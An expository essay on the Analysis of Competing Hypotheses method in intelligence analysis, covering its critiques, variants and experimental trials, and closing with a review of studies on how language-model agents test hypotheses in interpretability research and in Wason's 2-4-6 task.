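Mandel and colleagues complain that ACH has no clear definition of "consistent". The word could mean the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, or just a feeling that the two go together. These can differ greatly. If Iraq were planning a major attack, longer radio broadcasts might be very likely, but such an attack could still be unlikely after we hear them, because broadcasts get longer for many reasons.

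Heuer answers this objection in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* by suggesting that analysts can replace the pluses and minuses with numbers for how probable each item would be if the hypothesis were true. A British government handbook tells analysts to ask much the same question. The numbers make the ratings clear, but an analyst who has them can put them straight into Bayes' rule and no longer needs to count minuses.

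Unlike ACH, Bayes' rule also requires a starting probability for each hypothesis. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), a report by scientists advising the American intelligence agencies, criticises ACH for ignoring how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand. If A had initially been 20 times as probable as B in the example above, A would still have had a 60% chance of being true after the three results.

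Heuer tells analysts to list their assumptions along with the evidence, so a matrix can include background knowledge as a row, such as the claim that Iraq would not want to provoke another attack. But analysts can use a row only to record that something counts for or against a hypothesis, not that one hypothesis began 20 times as probable as another. Heuer avoided starting from what seems likely because intelligence agencies exist partly to prevent surprises, and he wanted to give improbable hypotheses "a fairer shake". Analysts could do that and still use starting probabilities, as long as they kept the improbable hypotheses on the list and looked for evidence about them.

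Adding up only the negative ratings can also produce strange results. Mandel and colleagues give an example in which one hypothesis has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The second ranks higher because its negative ratings total −1, compared with −2 for the first, although nearly all the supporting evidence favours the first.

They suspect the rule comes from misusing the philosopher Karl Popper's work. Popper argued that a single black swan can refute the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. That holds for universal statements, but intelligence analysts usually ask about particular cases, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon. A single report can rarely settle such a question, because the report may be mistaken.

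Heuer accepts that analysts cannot fully apply the scientific method to intuitive judgements. He calls the count only a "rough ranking" and insists that analysts must decide for themselves rather than defer to the matrix. This is a good defence against the charge that ACH forces people to accept absurd conclusions, but it weakens the method's protection against bias. Heuer tells analysts who disagree with the matrix that they must have left something out and should add it. An analyst with a favourite hypothesis could keep adding considerations until it wins, although other people could at least see what the analyst had added.

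Another difficulty is that two rows may not be separate pieces of evidence. In the Iraqi matrix, the longer broadcasts and the embassy precautions might both follow from a single order to prepare for another American raid. Suppose hypotheses A and B start out equally probable, and each of two reports is four times as probable under A as under B. If the reports are independent, the odds rise to 16 to 1 in favor of A, a probability of 94%. If the second report repeats the first, the odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

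Step 6 may reveal such a connection, because Heuer tells analysts to examine the sources of their key evidence, but the procedure has no way to correct the count. The analyst also has to decide how finely to divide the evidence, and Heuer offers no rule for doing so. Nicholaos Jones, a philosopher at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, showed that replacing one general item with several specific ones can change the ranking. He considered using the most general items or giving more weight to diagnostic ones, but rejected both remedies. He argues that weighting fails because the choice of how to divide the evidence remains arbitrary.

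The most serious problem is that the true hypothesis may be missing from the list. Heuer acknowledges this and cites psychological research showing that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities. He recommends brainstorming in a mixed group and reconsidering the list at step 4. A group can still miss the true hypothesis, particularly if its members share the same training, and ACH would then rank a wrong one first. If there is strong evidence against even the top-ranked hypothesis, the analyst should suspect that the true one is missing, but a wrong hypothesis can also fit all the listed evidence.

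The National Research Council warns that adding many improbable hypotheses can give a favoured hypothesis a misleadingly good score. An analyst who lists one serious rival and five improbable ones will reject most of the list without testing the favoured hypothesis very hard.

### Variants of the method

The software the CIA was using by 2007 kept the matrix but added ratings for the credibility and relevance of each item. Heuer also described plans for a shared version, in which analysts at different agencies would rate the same evidence separately and then compare their matrices. Many CIA users told him they liked ACH most for understanding why they disagreed with colleagues. Two people may find that they disagree about only one row in ten, and they can then discuss that row even if neither trusts the count.

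Marco Valtorta and colleagues made a more fundamental change in 2005 by combining ACH with Bayesian networks. A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, which often run from causes to their effects. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. The hypotheses get starting probabilities, and the tables replace the pluses and minuses, so supporting evidence counts as well as opposing evidence.

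The arrows account for dependence between pieces of evidence. In the Iraqi example, an analyst could add a variable for whether Iraq expects another raid, with arrows to both the broadcasts and the embassy precautions. Hearing longer broadcasts would then make it more probable that Iraq expects a raid, so the precautions would be less surprising and would add less to the case for retaliation. However, a network cannot supply a hypothesis that nobody has thought of.

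It also requires many more judgements. With six items that are each either present or absent, an analyst needs six probabilities per hypothesis if the items are independent, but 63 if any item might depend on any of the others. Analysts reduce this number by drawing only the arrows they think matter, so they can still mistakenly leave out an important connection.

Some intelligence officials object to using numbers at all. The US National Intelligence Council wrote that precise figures "would imply more rigor than we intend". The National Research Council disagreed, pointing out that words like "unlikely" mean different things to different people. It suggested that analysts show how their conclusions change when they vary the assumptions. In the example with three results, raising the 0.02 to 0.1 would reduce the probability of B from 93% to 73%.

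A single probability also hides how much evidence lies behind it. Simon Pope and Audun Jøsang addressed this in 2005 with a version of ACH based on *subjective logic*, in which an opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, adding up to 1. The opinion also includes a base rate, which is the probability one would assign without any specific evidence. The overall probability is:

belief + base rate × uncertainty

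An analyst with plenty of mixed evidence might have a belief of 0.6, a disbelief of 0.4 and no uncertainty. Another, with very little evidence, might have a belief of 0.2, no disbelief and an uncertainty of 0.8. With a base rate of 0.5, both arrive at a probability of 60%, but the uncertainty values show that the second analyst knows much less.

Other critics would rather change the form of the argument than the arithmetic. Tim van Gelder, a philosopher who works on argument mapping, objects that evidence is never consistent or inconsistent with a hypothesis on its own. Extra security at Iraqi embassies counts against "no retaliation" only if we assume that Iraq would not protect its embassies for purely defensive reasons. Since the United States had just bombed Baghdad, that assumption is doubtful, but the matrix has no cell for it. Nor can a matrix show how hypotheses are related, for example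 that minor and major attacks are both forms of retaliation. (A variant called structured ACH partly addresses this by letting analysts split a broad hypothesis into narrower ones as the evidence comes in.)

Van Gelder proposed *hypothesis mapping* as an alternative. The analyst draws a diagram with the arguments for and against each hypothesis below it, and can add objections to any of those arguments. The doubt about the embassies would appear under the claim it weakens. The diagram makes the reasoning easier to criticise, but analysts still need another way to combine many arguments of different strengths into a probability. In *Argument Mapping in Intelligence Analysis*, Johansson (2024) finds it unclear how much of ACH or of Bayesian analysis an argument map should include.

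## What experiments on Analysis of Competing Hypotheses found

Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes the method (ACH) as a "surprisingly effective, proven process" and recommends it to analysts who want to leave a record of what they considered and how they reached their judgement. Analysts who use ACH might become less biased towards their first hypothesis, get the right answer more often, reason more consistently, or leave a clearer record for colleagues to check. These benefits need separate tests, because an analyst can keep a clear record of poor reasoning.

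### The first experiments

Robert Folker, a master sergeant in the US Air Force, published the first experiment in January 2000. He compared ACH with less formal approaches (Federation of American Scientists, 2006). ACH helped intelligence analysts find the right answer to one problem but not to another, and both problems had fewer than 20 items of evidence (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004, *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*). The Federation overstated this result when it reported that Folker had found that ACH "offered significant advantage".

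Cheikes and colleagues ran a more demanding experiment, better known from its 2008 journal version (Lehner et al.). They recruited 24 employees of a large research company, 12 of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. Participants judged what caused an explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. The three hypotheses were that a crewman rammed the bags of gunpowder in too hard, that static electricity ignited them, and that the gun captain planted a device to kill himself and others. Nobody has settled the question, so the researchers could find plenty of evidence for each hypothesis. They presented 60 items of evidence in four rounds. The first two rounds favoured the ramming and sabotage hypotheses, and all the evidence against those two came in the last two rounds.

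Half of the participants, chosen at random, worked through a short ACH tutorial and then rated each item of evidence against all three hypotheses as they read it. The others read the same evidence and filled in the matrix only at the end. After each round, everyone divided 100 points among the hypotheses according to how likely they thought each was.

The researchers measured bias as the correlation between how strongly people believed a hypothesis after one round and how favourable to it they rated the next round's evidence. A positive correlation would mean that people's beliefs were probably influencing their ratings, and 0 would mean no link between the two.

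| Participants | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| The 12 with analytic experience | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| The 12 without | 0.19 | 0.77 |

Only the gap in the last row was statistically significant. ACH seemed to reduce bias in people who had never been analysts, but it had no measurable effect on analysts, the group Heuer designed it for.

Even the favourable result is weak evidence. The last row compares only seven people with five, and the significance test treated each person's nine pairs of scores as nine separate observations, which overstates the evidence for a difference. The researchers also had not recruited people by experience, so they could not balance the groups on it.

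When the researchers had judged an item to count for or against a hypothesis, participants rated it the opposite way in only 14 of 984 ratings. They recognised evidence against the hypothesis they favoured, but gave it less weight than evidence for it. They also read meaning into items that the researchers considered neutral. Without ACH, 61 of 78 such mistakes in the last three rounds treated the item as supporting a hypothesis. With ACH, there were more mistakes, but they were almost evenly split, with 53 of 101 treating the item as supportive. The more even split is an improvement of a sort, although the mistakes did not particularly favour the hypothesis a person already believed.

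Nor did ACH users find it noticeably easier to give up a first answer. After all 60 items, both groups still gave the ramming hypothesis the most points, although by the researchers' own ratings static electricity had the best balance of evidence. (Participants often disagreed with those ratings, so some may have had good reason to stay where they were.)

### A task with a known answer

The USS Iowa experiment could not test accuracy because nobody could say who was right, but a trial of 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation could. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the analysts' written workings, and Mandel and colleagues examined the probabilities the analysts gave afterwards.

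The analysts had an average of 14 months' experience on the job. Half of them, chosen at random, took a half-day course in ACH and were required to use it. The other half could use any approach they liked, but their instructions told them to consider how likely all the hypotheses were, name the most diagnostic information and explain why they rejected the alternatives. ACH also asks for these things, so any benefit of ACH may have looked smaller than it was.

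The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 attributes were in each tribe. For example, the man was under 40, as were 90% of the Conda and Dengo tribes but only 10% of the other two. The researchers told the analysts to trust the information because the man had taken a truth serum. If the attributes are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives Conda the highest probability, 46%.

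Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH correctly chose Conda (36%), as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer (33%). Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. With groups this small, the result is compatible with a sizeable effect in either direction. A rough 95% confidence interval for ACH's effect on the success rate runs from a decrease of 24 percentage points to an increase of 29.

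We can also work out what ACH would recommend here if an analyst followed it perfectly. Suppose the analyst rates an attribute "highly inconsistent" (−2) with a tribe if only 10% of its members would match the captive, "inconsistent" (−1) if 25% would, and neutral or better if 40% or more would. The last two columns below follow from these ratings and the percentages the analysts received.

| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability | Probability if we ignore population shares | ACH score |
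|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 36% | −7 |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 16% | −7 |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 33% | −7 |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 15% | −7 |

All four tribes tie. If the analyst also counts 40% as inconsistent, Dengo drops to last place, although it is the second most likely. Ties were common in practice too. Twenty of the 25 ACH users gave at least two tribes the same rank, compared with three of the 16 other analysts whose rankings the researchers could assess.

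ACH has no step for considering starting probabilities, which here are the tribes' shares of the population. The fourth column shows the effect of leaving them out. An analyst who weighed all 12 attributes perfectly but ignored the population shares would choose Acanda, the smallest tribe. Three of the 25 ACH users took the shares into account, compared with 13 of the 25 others. The training seems to have led people to ignore relevant information that about half of them would otherwise have used.

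This was only one problem, and counting inconsistencies happens to be useless on it. ACH might have done better with different percentages.

### What the analysts did with the method

Dhami and colleagues read each analyst's notes to see which steps they had followed. Some totals for the group without ACH are smaller because some of its analysts left no workings that the researchers could assess.

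| What the notes showed | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Picked out all 12 items of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Compared hypotheses by inconsistent evidence alone | 5 of 25 | 0 of 20 |
| Applied their rating scale consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
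| Reached a conclusion that matched their own ratings | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The fourth row concerns the central rule of ACH, which is to count only the evidence against each hypothesis. Nineteen of the trained analysts, or four out of five, broke it by adding up the supporting evidence as well. This was partly justified, because supporting evidence carries information too. British defence intelligence also tells analysts, in its own handbook, to add up scores for how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis. In an earlier study that Dhami and colleagues cite, army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions.

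The trial therefore tested ACH as trained people use it. It can't show what would happen if everyone followed the rules, although the four-way tie gives some idea.

ACH did make analysts more thorough. They overlooked less evidence, and many more of them checked their assumptions, although only the ACH group had been instructed to. The last step of ACH, in which analysts say what would change their minds, worked less well. Of the 68 future signs that ACH users listed, 22 would have supported their conclusion, 19 would have counted against it, and the other 27 could have gone either way.

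The results for consistency are worse. Mandel and colleagues show how the rating scale can lead analysts who agree on the evidence to different conclusions. Three analysts may agree that five items count weakly against hypothesis A and that three items count more strongly against B. If they differ only in how readily they use −2, one can favour A, another can favour B, and the third can find a tie. Heuer's instructions do not define the boundary between "inconsistent" and "highly inconsistent".

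But the 64% and 100% in the last row of the table are not quite comparable. Nine of the untrained analysts left no scores, so nobody could tell whether they had contradicted themselves. Every ACH user produced a matrix, so the researchers could see that nine of them had reached conclusions their own ratings did not support. This is about the best evidence that ACH leaves a clearer record, but it is indirect, because the trial did not test whether colleagues or managers who read a matrix find more mistakes than those who read ordinary notes.

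Afterwards, all 50 analysts gave a probability for each tribe. Since the captive belonged to exactly one tribe, the four probabilities should have added up to 100%. The totals averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other group. The ACH group's estimates were wrong by an average of 26 percentage points per tribe, compared with 21 for the other group and 33 for random numbers. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant, though the ACH group did worse on both measures.

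One clear benefit of ACH was that analysts who used it rated the usefulness of each attribute far more accurately. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with the attributes' real usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group. Yet ACH users who judged usefulness well gave no more accurate probabilities than those who judged it badly, whereas in the other group, better judges of usefulness also gave more accurate probabilities. Mandel and colleagues tentatively suggest that working along the rows of a matrix helps people see how useful each item is, but that ACH then gives them only a crude count for combining the items.

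### Trials that looked for bias

The British trial measured bias only through the analysts' notes. Other researchers tried to induce a preference and then tested whether ACH weakened it, or let people seek one-sided evidence.

Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office taught to British analysts, using a scenario adapted from the intelligence about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. Product on Purpose's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)* (2026), an entry in a library of reasoning techniques, reports that ACH had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias or on the tendency to be swayed by the order in which information arrives. The trial was small, so Whitesmith had somewhat less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit. The possibility that someone was lying, which is the problem Heuer originally had in mind, had the most influence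 on participants' judgements of whether information was credible.

In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students either an introduction to ACH or general information about biases. The students then read about a crime with a main suspect and chose six questions to ask from a list of 24. Both groups mostly chose questions that could clear the suspect, so there was little bias for ACH to remove. The two groups also rated the suspect's guilt about equally. Only around a third of the students who had learned ACH said they had used the matrix.

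In 2025, Jana Otzipka had 222 law students assess an ambiguous homicide investigation and met the same difficulty, because the students showed no confirmation bias to begin with. But according to Product on Purpose, those who used ACH became more confident in their assessments of guilt without becoming more accurate or less biased. If that result holds up, the audit trail also carries a risk, because a completed matrix may make a conclusion feel better supported than it is.

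A second trial by the same researcher did find some bias. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, recruited 159 psychologists and psychology students who knew how German courts assess whether a witness statement is credible. All read about the same child sexual abuse case, but the researchers told some that the defence had hired them, some that the alleged victim's side had, and some that the court had.

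Participants working for the defence gave more emphasis to evidence against the statement than those working for the alleged victim's side. ACH did not reduce this difference. It also did not change the credibility ratings, but those had not differed between the three sides in the first place. Otzipka and Volbert wanted at least 206 participants but accepted fewer after too many volunteers failed a test of background knowledge.

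The comparison group also had unusually good instructions. Since 1999, German courts have required these experts to consider alternative hypotheses and try to reject them before accepting an allegation. The comparison group followed that standard, so both groups were considering alternatives. Adding Heuer's matrix and steps brought no detectable improvement, but the trial did not test how experts would do without being told to consider alternatives.

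### Rows and columns

Mandeep Dhami and four other researchers studied the matrix itself in 2024. They gave 161 students and staff at a British university problems that each included two hypotheses, 12 items of evidence and the ratings. In the key problem, hypothesis A had more evidence in its favour, but B came out ahead if people also considered the evidence against each. Choosing A therefore suggested that someone had looked only at supporting evidence.

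One group saw Heuer's layout, with the hypotheses across the top. Another saw the same matrix with one hypothesis per row, and a third read the information as paragraphs. Most people who saw Heuer's layout or read the paragraphs chose A, but most who saw the hypotheses in rows chose B. The layout did not affect whether people changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed.

The researchers suggest that a row is easier to read than a column, so giving each hypothesis its own row lets people take in everything about it at once. But Heuer meant his layout to help analysts rate the evidence, and in this experiment the ratings were already filled in. The best layout for rating the evidence may not be the best one for adding up the ratings, and an analyst could swap the rows and columns between the two steps.

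In a second study, the same team gave similar problems to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. Two-thirds weighed the evidence on both sides, 19% seemed to rely only on supporting evidence, and 15% only on opposing evidence, as ACH recommends. When the researchers changed which items were credible, 98% of those who weighed both sides changed their answer accordingly, compared with only a third of those who relied on opposing evidence. That last group had just nine people, so its exact figure is unreliable, but the study gives some reason to doubt that analysts generally need a method that steers them towards opposing evidence.

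These problems supplied two hypotheses, though, and confirmation bias can also affect which hypotheses people think of and what evidence they look for. The Dutch analysts may well be biased at those stages.

### Uncertain evidence and full compliance

One could object that the tribe problem uses exact percentages, which real intelligence does not come with, and that the analysts hardly followed ACH. The trial in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) addresses both objections. In it, 227 Canadian graduates recruited online decided whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists.

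Each case contained reports from two informants and a background check that described one answer as "likely" or "highly likely". Each informant had a grade on NATO's scale for human sources, which runs from "completely reliable" to "reliability cannot be judged". An online form led the ACH group through making the ratings and adding them up, so they could not skip those steps unnoticed.

Participants first said what probability they attached to each phrase and grade, and Karvetski and Mandel used Bayes' rule to work out what each person should conclude from those probabilities. Because the cases had no correct answers, the trial tested whether people's conclusions were consistent with their own probabilities and could not test accuracy directly.

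ACH did not improve people's judgment. In both groups, the two probabilities people gave added up to more than 100%. People were also far too cautious, giving probabilities that were 13 percentage points from 50/50 on average when their own reading of the evidence implied 33. In each group, about a quarter of final choices contradicted the probabilities the person had just given.

The six cases formed three pairs. The second case in each pair had the same evidence as the first, but with "gang member" and "street artist" swapped, so a consistent person would swap the probabilities too. ACH users deviated from this by 22 percentage points on average and the other participants by 18, a small difference at the edge of statistical significance. Karvetski and Mandel think ACH may add noise because it requires many extra judgements on loosely defined scales.

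The completed matrices also show that people gave weight to worthless evidence. If an informant is as likely to be wrong as right, their claim that the suspect is a street artist should not affect the comparison. In the ACH users' ratings, such a claim counted about a third as much as one from an informant they considered certain to be right. People seem to have rated the content of the claim and partly forgotten who made it. ACH did not prevent this, and we can't tell whether ACH caused it because the other group didn't fill in a matrix.

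Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment they ran with Irwin, in which participants gave probabilities before and after using ACH. The probabilities were less consistent with each other afterwards, and participants were not significantly more or less accurate than a comparison group. They tended to count two clues as separate evidence even when one always accompanied the other. When the researchers made the overlap more obvious, the double counting got worse.

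### Whether the trials resemble real analysis

Mandel and colleagues quote a 2017 review that was much more favorable to ACH, calling it effective, with "a highly credible evidence base". They reject that conclusion because the studies behind it were small and the Iowa experiment had found no benefit for analysts. Two of them have worked with people who teach techniques like ACH, and report that they often met the attitude that analysts have "nothing to lose" by using it. The British trial gives some reason to dispute this, because many ACH users in it ignored the population shares.

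The ACH group ranked the hypotheses no better than the group without ACH. Across the four tribes, the average correlation with the correct order was 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without. ACH therefore can't be defended here on the grounds that it is supposed to rank hypotheses rather than produce probabilities. Defenders can also argue that the tribe problem looks nothing like intelligence work, where nobody hands analysts a complete list of hypotheses and a table of percentages.

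Mandel and colleagues answer the first point by arguing that real problems are harder, because the evidence may be vague or deliberately misleading and the hypotheses may overlap. They see no reason why a method that does not help with a simple problem should help with a difficult one.

This argument is persuasive about combining evidence, where exact and trustworthy figures should help every method. It is less persuasive about the rest of ACH. The US government manual recommends the method for cases with "a large amount of data to absorb", when people are likely to lose track. The tribe problem had 12 items and each graffiti case had three. Easy problems lack some of the difficulties a matrix might help with, so its failure to help there does not prove that it would fail with hundreds of reports.

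Most of the trials also supplied the hypotheses, so they couldn't test Heuer's first step, in which a varied group tries to think of every possible explanation. In the British trial, all the untrained analysts and 23 of the 25 who used ACH identified the four tribes, because the tribes were named on the page. Dhami and colleagues mention two related experiments that counted how many hypotheses people came up with, in which ACH had no consistent advantage. But those experiments involved 27 junior engineers, and some of those in the comparison groups already knew ACH.

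There is equally little evidence about teams. Users of ACH told Heuer that the matrix helped them see where they disagreed. In the one group experiment that Dhami and colleagues discuss, nine teams of three students used a shared version of ACH and still showed confirmation bias. The bias was stronger when team members had started with similar beliefs. Every team used ACH, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias would have been worse without it.

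ACH has therefore mostly failed to correct analysts' judgement in several fair tests. Hardly any fair tests have examined whether it helps people think of more explanations or helps a team locate a disagreement. Product on Purpose similarly rejects ACH as a remedy for bias, but suggests that listing rival explanations first and keeping a record that colleagues can inspect may still be useful.

### Correcting and averaging the answers

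Intelligence agencies can also improve estimates after analysts have made them. Mandel and colleagues tried two ways of doing this with the answers from the British trial.

The first is *recalibration*, which here means adjusting each person's probabilities so that they add up to 100%. If an analyst gives the four tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, and the smallest overall adjustment takes 5 points off each. This adjustment reduced the average error from 23 percentage points per tribe to 15. Dividing each probability by the total instead reduced it to 13. ACH users improved most because their totals had been furthest from 100%, and afterwards the two groups were about equally accurate.

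The second step is to average the corrected answers of several people. Averaging the answers of all 50 analysts gave an error of 9 points, 61% below the original figure. Groups of three achieved most of that gain.

These numbers overstate how much the analysts knew. Someone who knew nothing and gave every tribe 25% would have an error of about 13 points, which is lower than the typical analyst's error after the first kind of recalibration. Averaging also reduces the error of random answers by a similar amount, because the average for each tribe approaches 25% as more answers are included. Mandel and colleagues point this out. Their better evidence is that averaging steadily improved how the analysts' answers ranked the tribes, but did not do so for random answers. The analysts' answers therefore did contain some knowledge, which individual mistakes obscured.

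Averaging people's judgements may work less well if everyone uses ACH first. In the experiment with Irwin, participants' combined judgements were more accurate before they used ACH than after, and the difference grew with the size of the group.

Both corrections require people to agree on the list of hypotheses and give numerical answers. Recalibration also requires that exactly one hypothesis is true. Neither helps if the true explanation is missing from the list, and averaging preserves any mistake that everyone makes.

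Training is another option, and it has had some success. Karvetski and Mandel cite a study in which only 53% of intelligence analysts chose, in all eight problems, the hypothesis they had rated more probable. After brief training in Bayesian reasoning, 83% did. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues ran an experiment with most of the national risk analysts in one European country and found that debiasing training reduced confirmation bias (*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*).

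Simply telling people to consider the other side is less reliable. Otzipka and Volbert describe experiments in which mock expert witnesses received that instruction, or alternative scenarios, and still favoured the side that had hired them.

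## Language-model agents that test hypotheses

Researchers who tested ACH had to piece together the analysts' reasoning from their notes, and some analysts left no notes that could be assessed. Language-model agents leave a fuller record. An agent is a language model running in a loop. It requests an experiment or writes code, a program runs it and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. The log contains every experiment, so researchers can check whether the agent ever ran a test that could distinguish its hypothesis from a rival. They can also give the agent hundreds of problems whose answers they already know.

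Agents also matter here because they now do interpretability research themselves. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes in *you and your research agent* how it has agents run experiments in notebooks, for example to locate memorised text among the neurons of GPT-2. Tan (2025) argues in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field suits agents because every experiment runs on a computer. He thinks the difficulty has moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting what they report.

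### One hypothesis at a time

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces an agent called HYVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), which starts from an already located circuit and works out what each component does. For each component, HYVE examines its activity, proposes a single hypothesis, plans an intervention such as ablation or patching, and decides whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis. It moves to the next component if the hypothesis is supported and otherwise proposes another, up to a limit of three.

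HYVE's instructions require it to treat an ambiguous result as a refutation, which is a sensible guard against biased interpretation. But they require the agent to state only what should happen if the hypothesis is correct, not what a rival hypothesis would predict, so it considers just one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio.

Khan and colleagues tested HYVE on 84 small transformers whose circuits contain 163 components with known roles. The roles are known because other researchers had derived the circuits from short programs, then retrained the networks to resemble ordinary ones. HYVE gave each component one of five labels, such as "mapper" (transforms each position separately) or "aggregator" (summarises several positions), and then described the task the whole circuit performs. The table also shows HYVE's results without the validation step, when its first hypothesis became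 its answer.

| Model running HYVE | Correct labels | Without validation | Correct task | Without validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 70% | 63% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 73% | 75% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 69% | 83% | 69% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 68% | 25% | 24% |

The label scores are less impressive than they look, because three of the labels apply only to MLP layers and two only to attention heads. Labeling every MLP layer a mapper and every head an aggregator would be correct 64% of the time. HYVE's written descriptions of the components, which are a harder test, scored between 0.25 and 0.59 out of 1.

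Validation raised the accuracy of the three stronger models by 4 to 7 percentage points on labels and 3 to 14 on tasks, so most of their accuracy came from the first hypothesis. Khan and colleagues still insist that nobody should accept an untested guess as a mechanistic explanation. This seems right, because a reader can't tell the good guesses from the bad ones.

The quality of the tests was part of the trouble. Two people rated the validation plans for 17 components from 0 (does not test the hypothesis) to 2 (tests it fully). GPT-5.4's plans averaged 1.71 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 1.24, but only 52% of GPT-5.4's attempts to run code worked, compared with 93% of Claude's. In one weak plan, the hypothesis was that an MLP layer detects spam by combining features from earlier words. The agent planned to patch the layer, ablate one neuron and look for a drop in performance. A drop would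 show that the layer matters, but not that it combines features from earlier words.

Without HYVE's workflow, an agent may not run any causal interventions. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, running the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases, relied on observation in 12, and in the other four inferred the task from the sample inputs and outputs without loading the network. Yet it identified the task as often as HYVE did, about 77% of the time, so someone who saw only its answers could not tell which ones it had tested. The equal accuracy fits a broader finding in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, that tools for reading a model's internals have so far given interpretability agents no clear advantage.

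HYVE also explained ten components that Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model, uses to add three numbers. Human raters judged eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions correct and two partly correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions for the small networks, got one right and seven wrong. It often took a signal in the logit lens as proof that a component caused the answer.

### Several hypotheses at a time

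An obvious remedy is to make the agent list rival hypotheses. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, did this with an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. In each round, the agent studied the latest results, wrote three to five possible explanations, and chose the next experiments. It could use the logit lens, patching and attention patterns, and write its own test sentences. For example, it tried the Mary and John task with verbs other than "gave" and with companies in place of people.

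Haklay and colleagues compared the agent with a single-pass system, in which the same model received a fixed set of results and described the component straight away. They used six circuits that people had already explained and scored each description by whether GPT-5 matched it to the right published role. The agent did about as well as the single-pass system, despite averaging 14 tool calls per component.

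The two systems differed in several ways, so comparing them does not show that listing rival hypotheses is useless. The agent chose its own experiments and worked through 4.5 rounds on average, while the single-pass system got its results from ten prompts, with randomly chosen sentences for patching. The single-pass system could also have weighed several roles before it answered. Measuring the value of listing rivals would require comparing the agent with a second one that had the same tools and budget but could consider only one hypothesis at a time.

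Memory of published results also makes the comparison harder to interpret. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the Mary and John circuit without letting it run any experiments, it recited the head numbers and their published roles. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of remembering them too. For another circuit, Claude guessed an algorithm close to the published one. If the agent and the judge both start near the expected answer, better experiments can't help much. Khan and colleagues left the Mary and John task out of their benchmark for this reason. An agent can also lose marks for a correct answer when the published role is itself doubtful, as with one head in Pythia-160M.

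Haklay and colleagues tested how far Claude relied on memory by mixing the experimental results with shuffled versions of themselves. Both systems became much less accurate once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so they were not working from memory alone. Accuracy barely changed at lower proportions, where Claude may have remembered the answer or still detected the real pattern.

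In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) report a better result for an agent that also proposes competing hypotheses. Its explanations of internal features in Gemma 2 models were better than labels written in a single pass. But the agent also ran repeated experiments with targeted prompts, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the competing hypotheses.

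### The 2-4-6 task

Wason's number game removes most of these complications, because the rule is known and the only thing to choose is the next test. Jhaveri and colleagues started each game with three numbers that fitted several possible rules. The model then alternated between guessing the rule and testing a new set of numbers, for up to 45 turns. Their eleven test subjects were really eight models, three of which they ran both with and without written reasoning before each answer:

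- with reasoning: Qwen3 in three sizes, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro;
- without reasoning: the same three Qwen3 models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o.

All eleven models mostly tested numbers that fit their current guess. Their success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 model without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and models that tested more numbers that didn't fit their guess tended to do better.

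Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. In the first, the model has to pick a property of its last test and construct a new test with the opposite property. In the second, the DAX and MED version of the task, the model has to look for two rules instead of one.

| Average success | No extra prompt | Think in opposites | Look for two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
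| Six models with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five models without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

With reasoning, the two prompts together raised average success from 42% to 56%. Without it, the prompt to look for two rules lowered success in three of the five models, and Qwen3-32B fell from 33% to 10%. A prompt that helps one model test its ideas can evidently just give another model more to keep track of.

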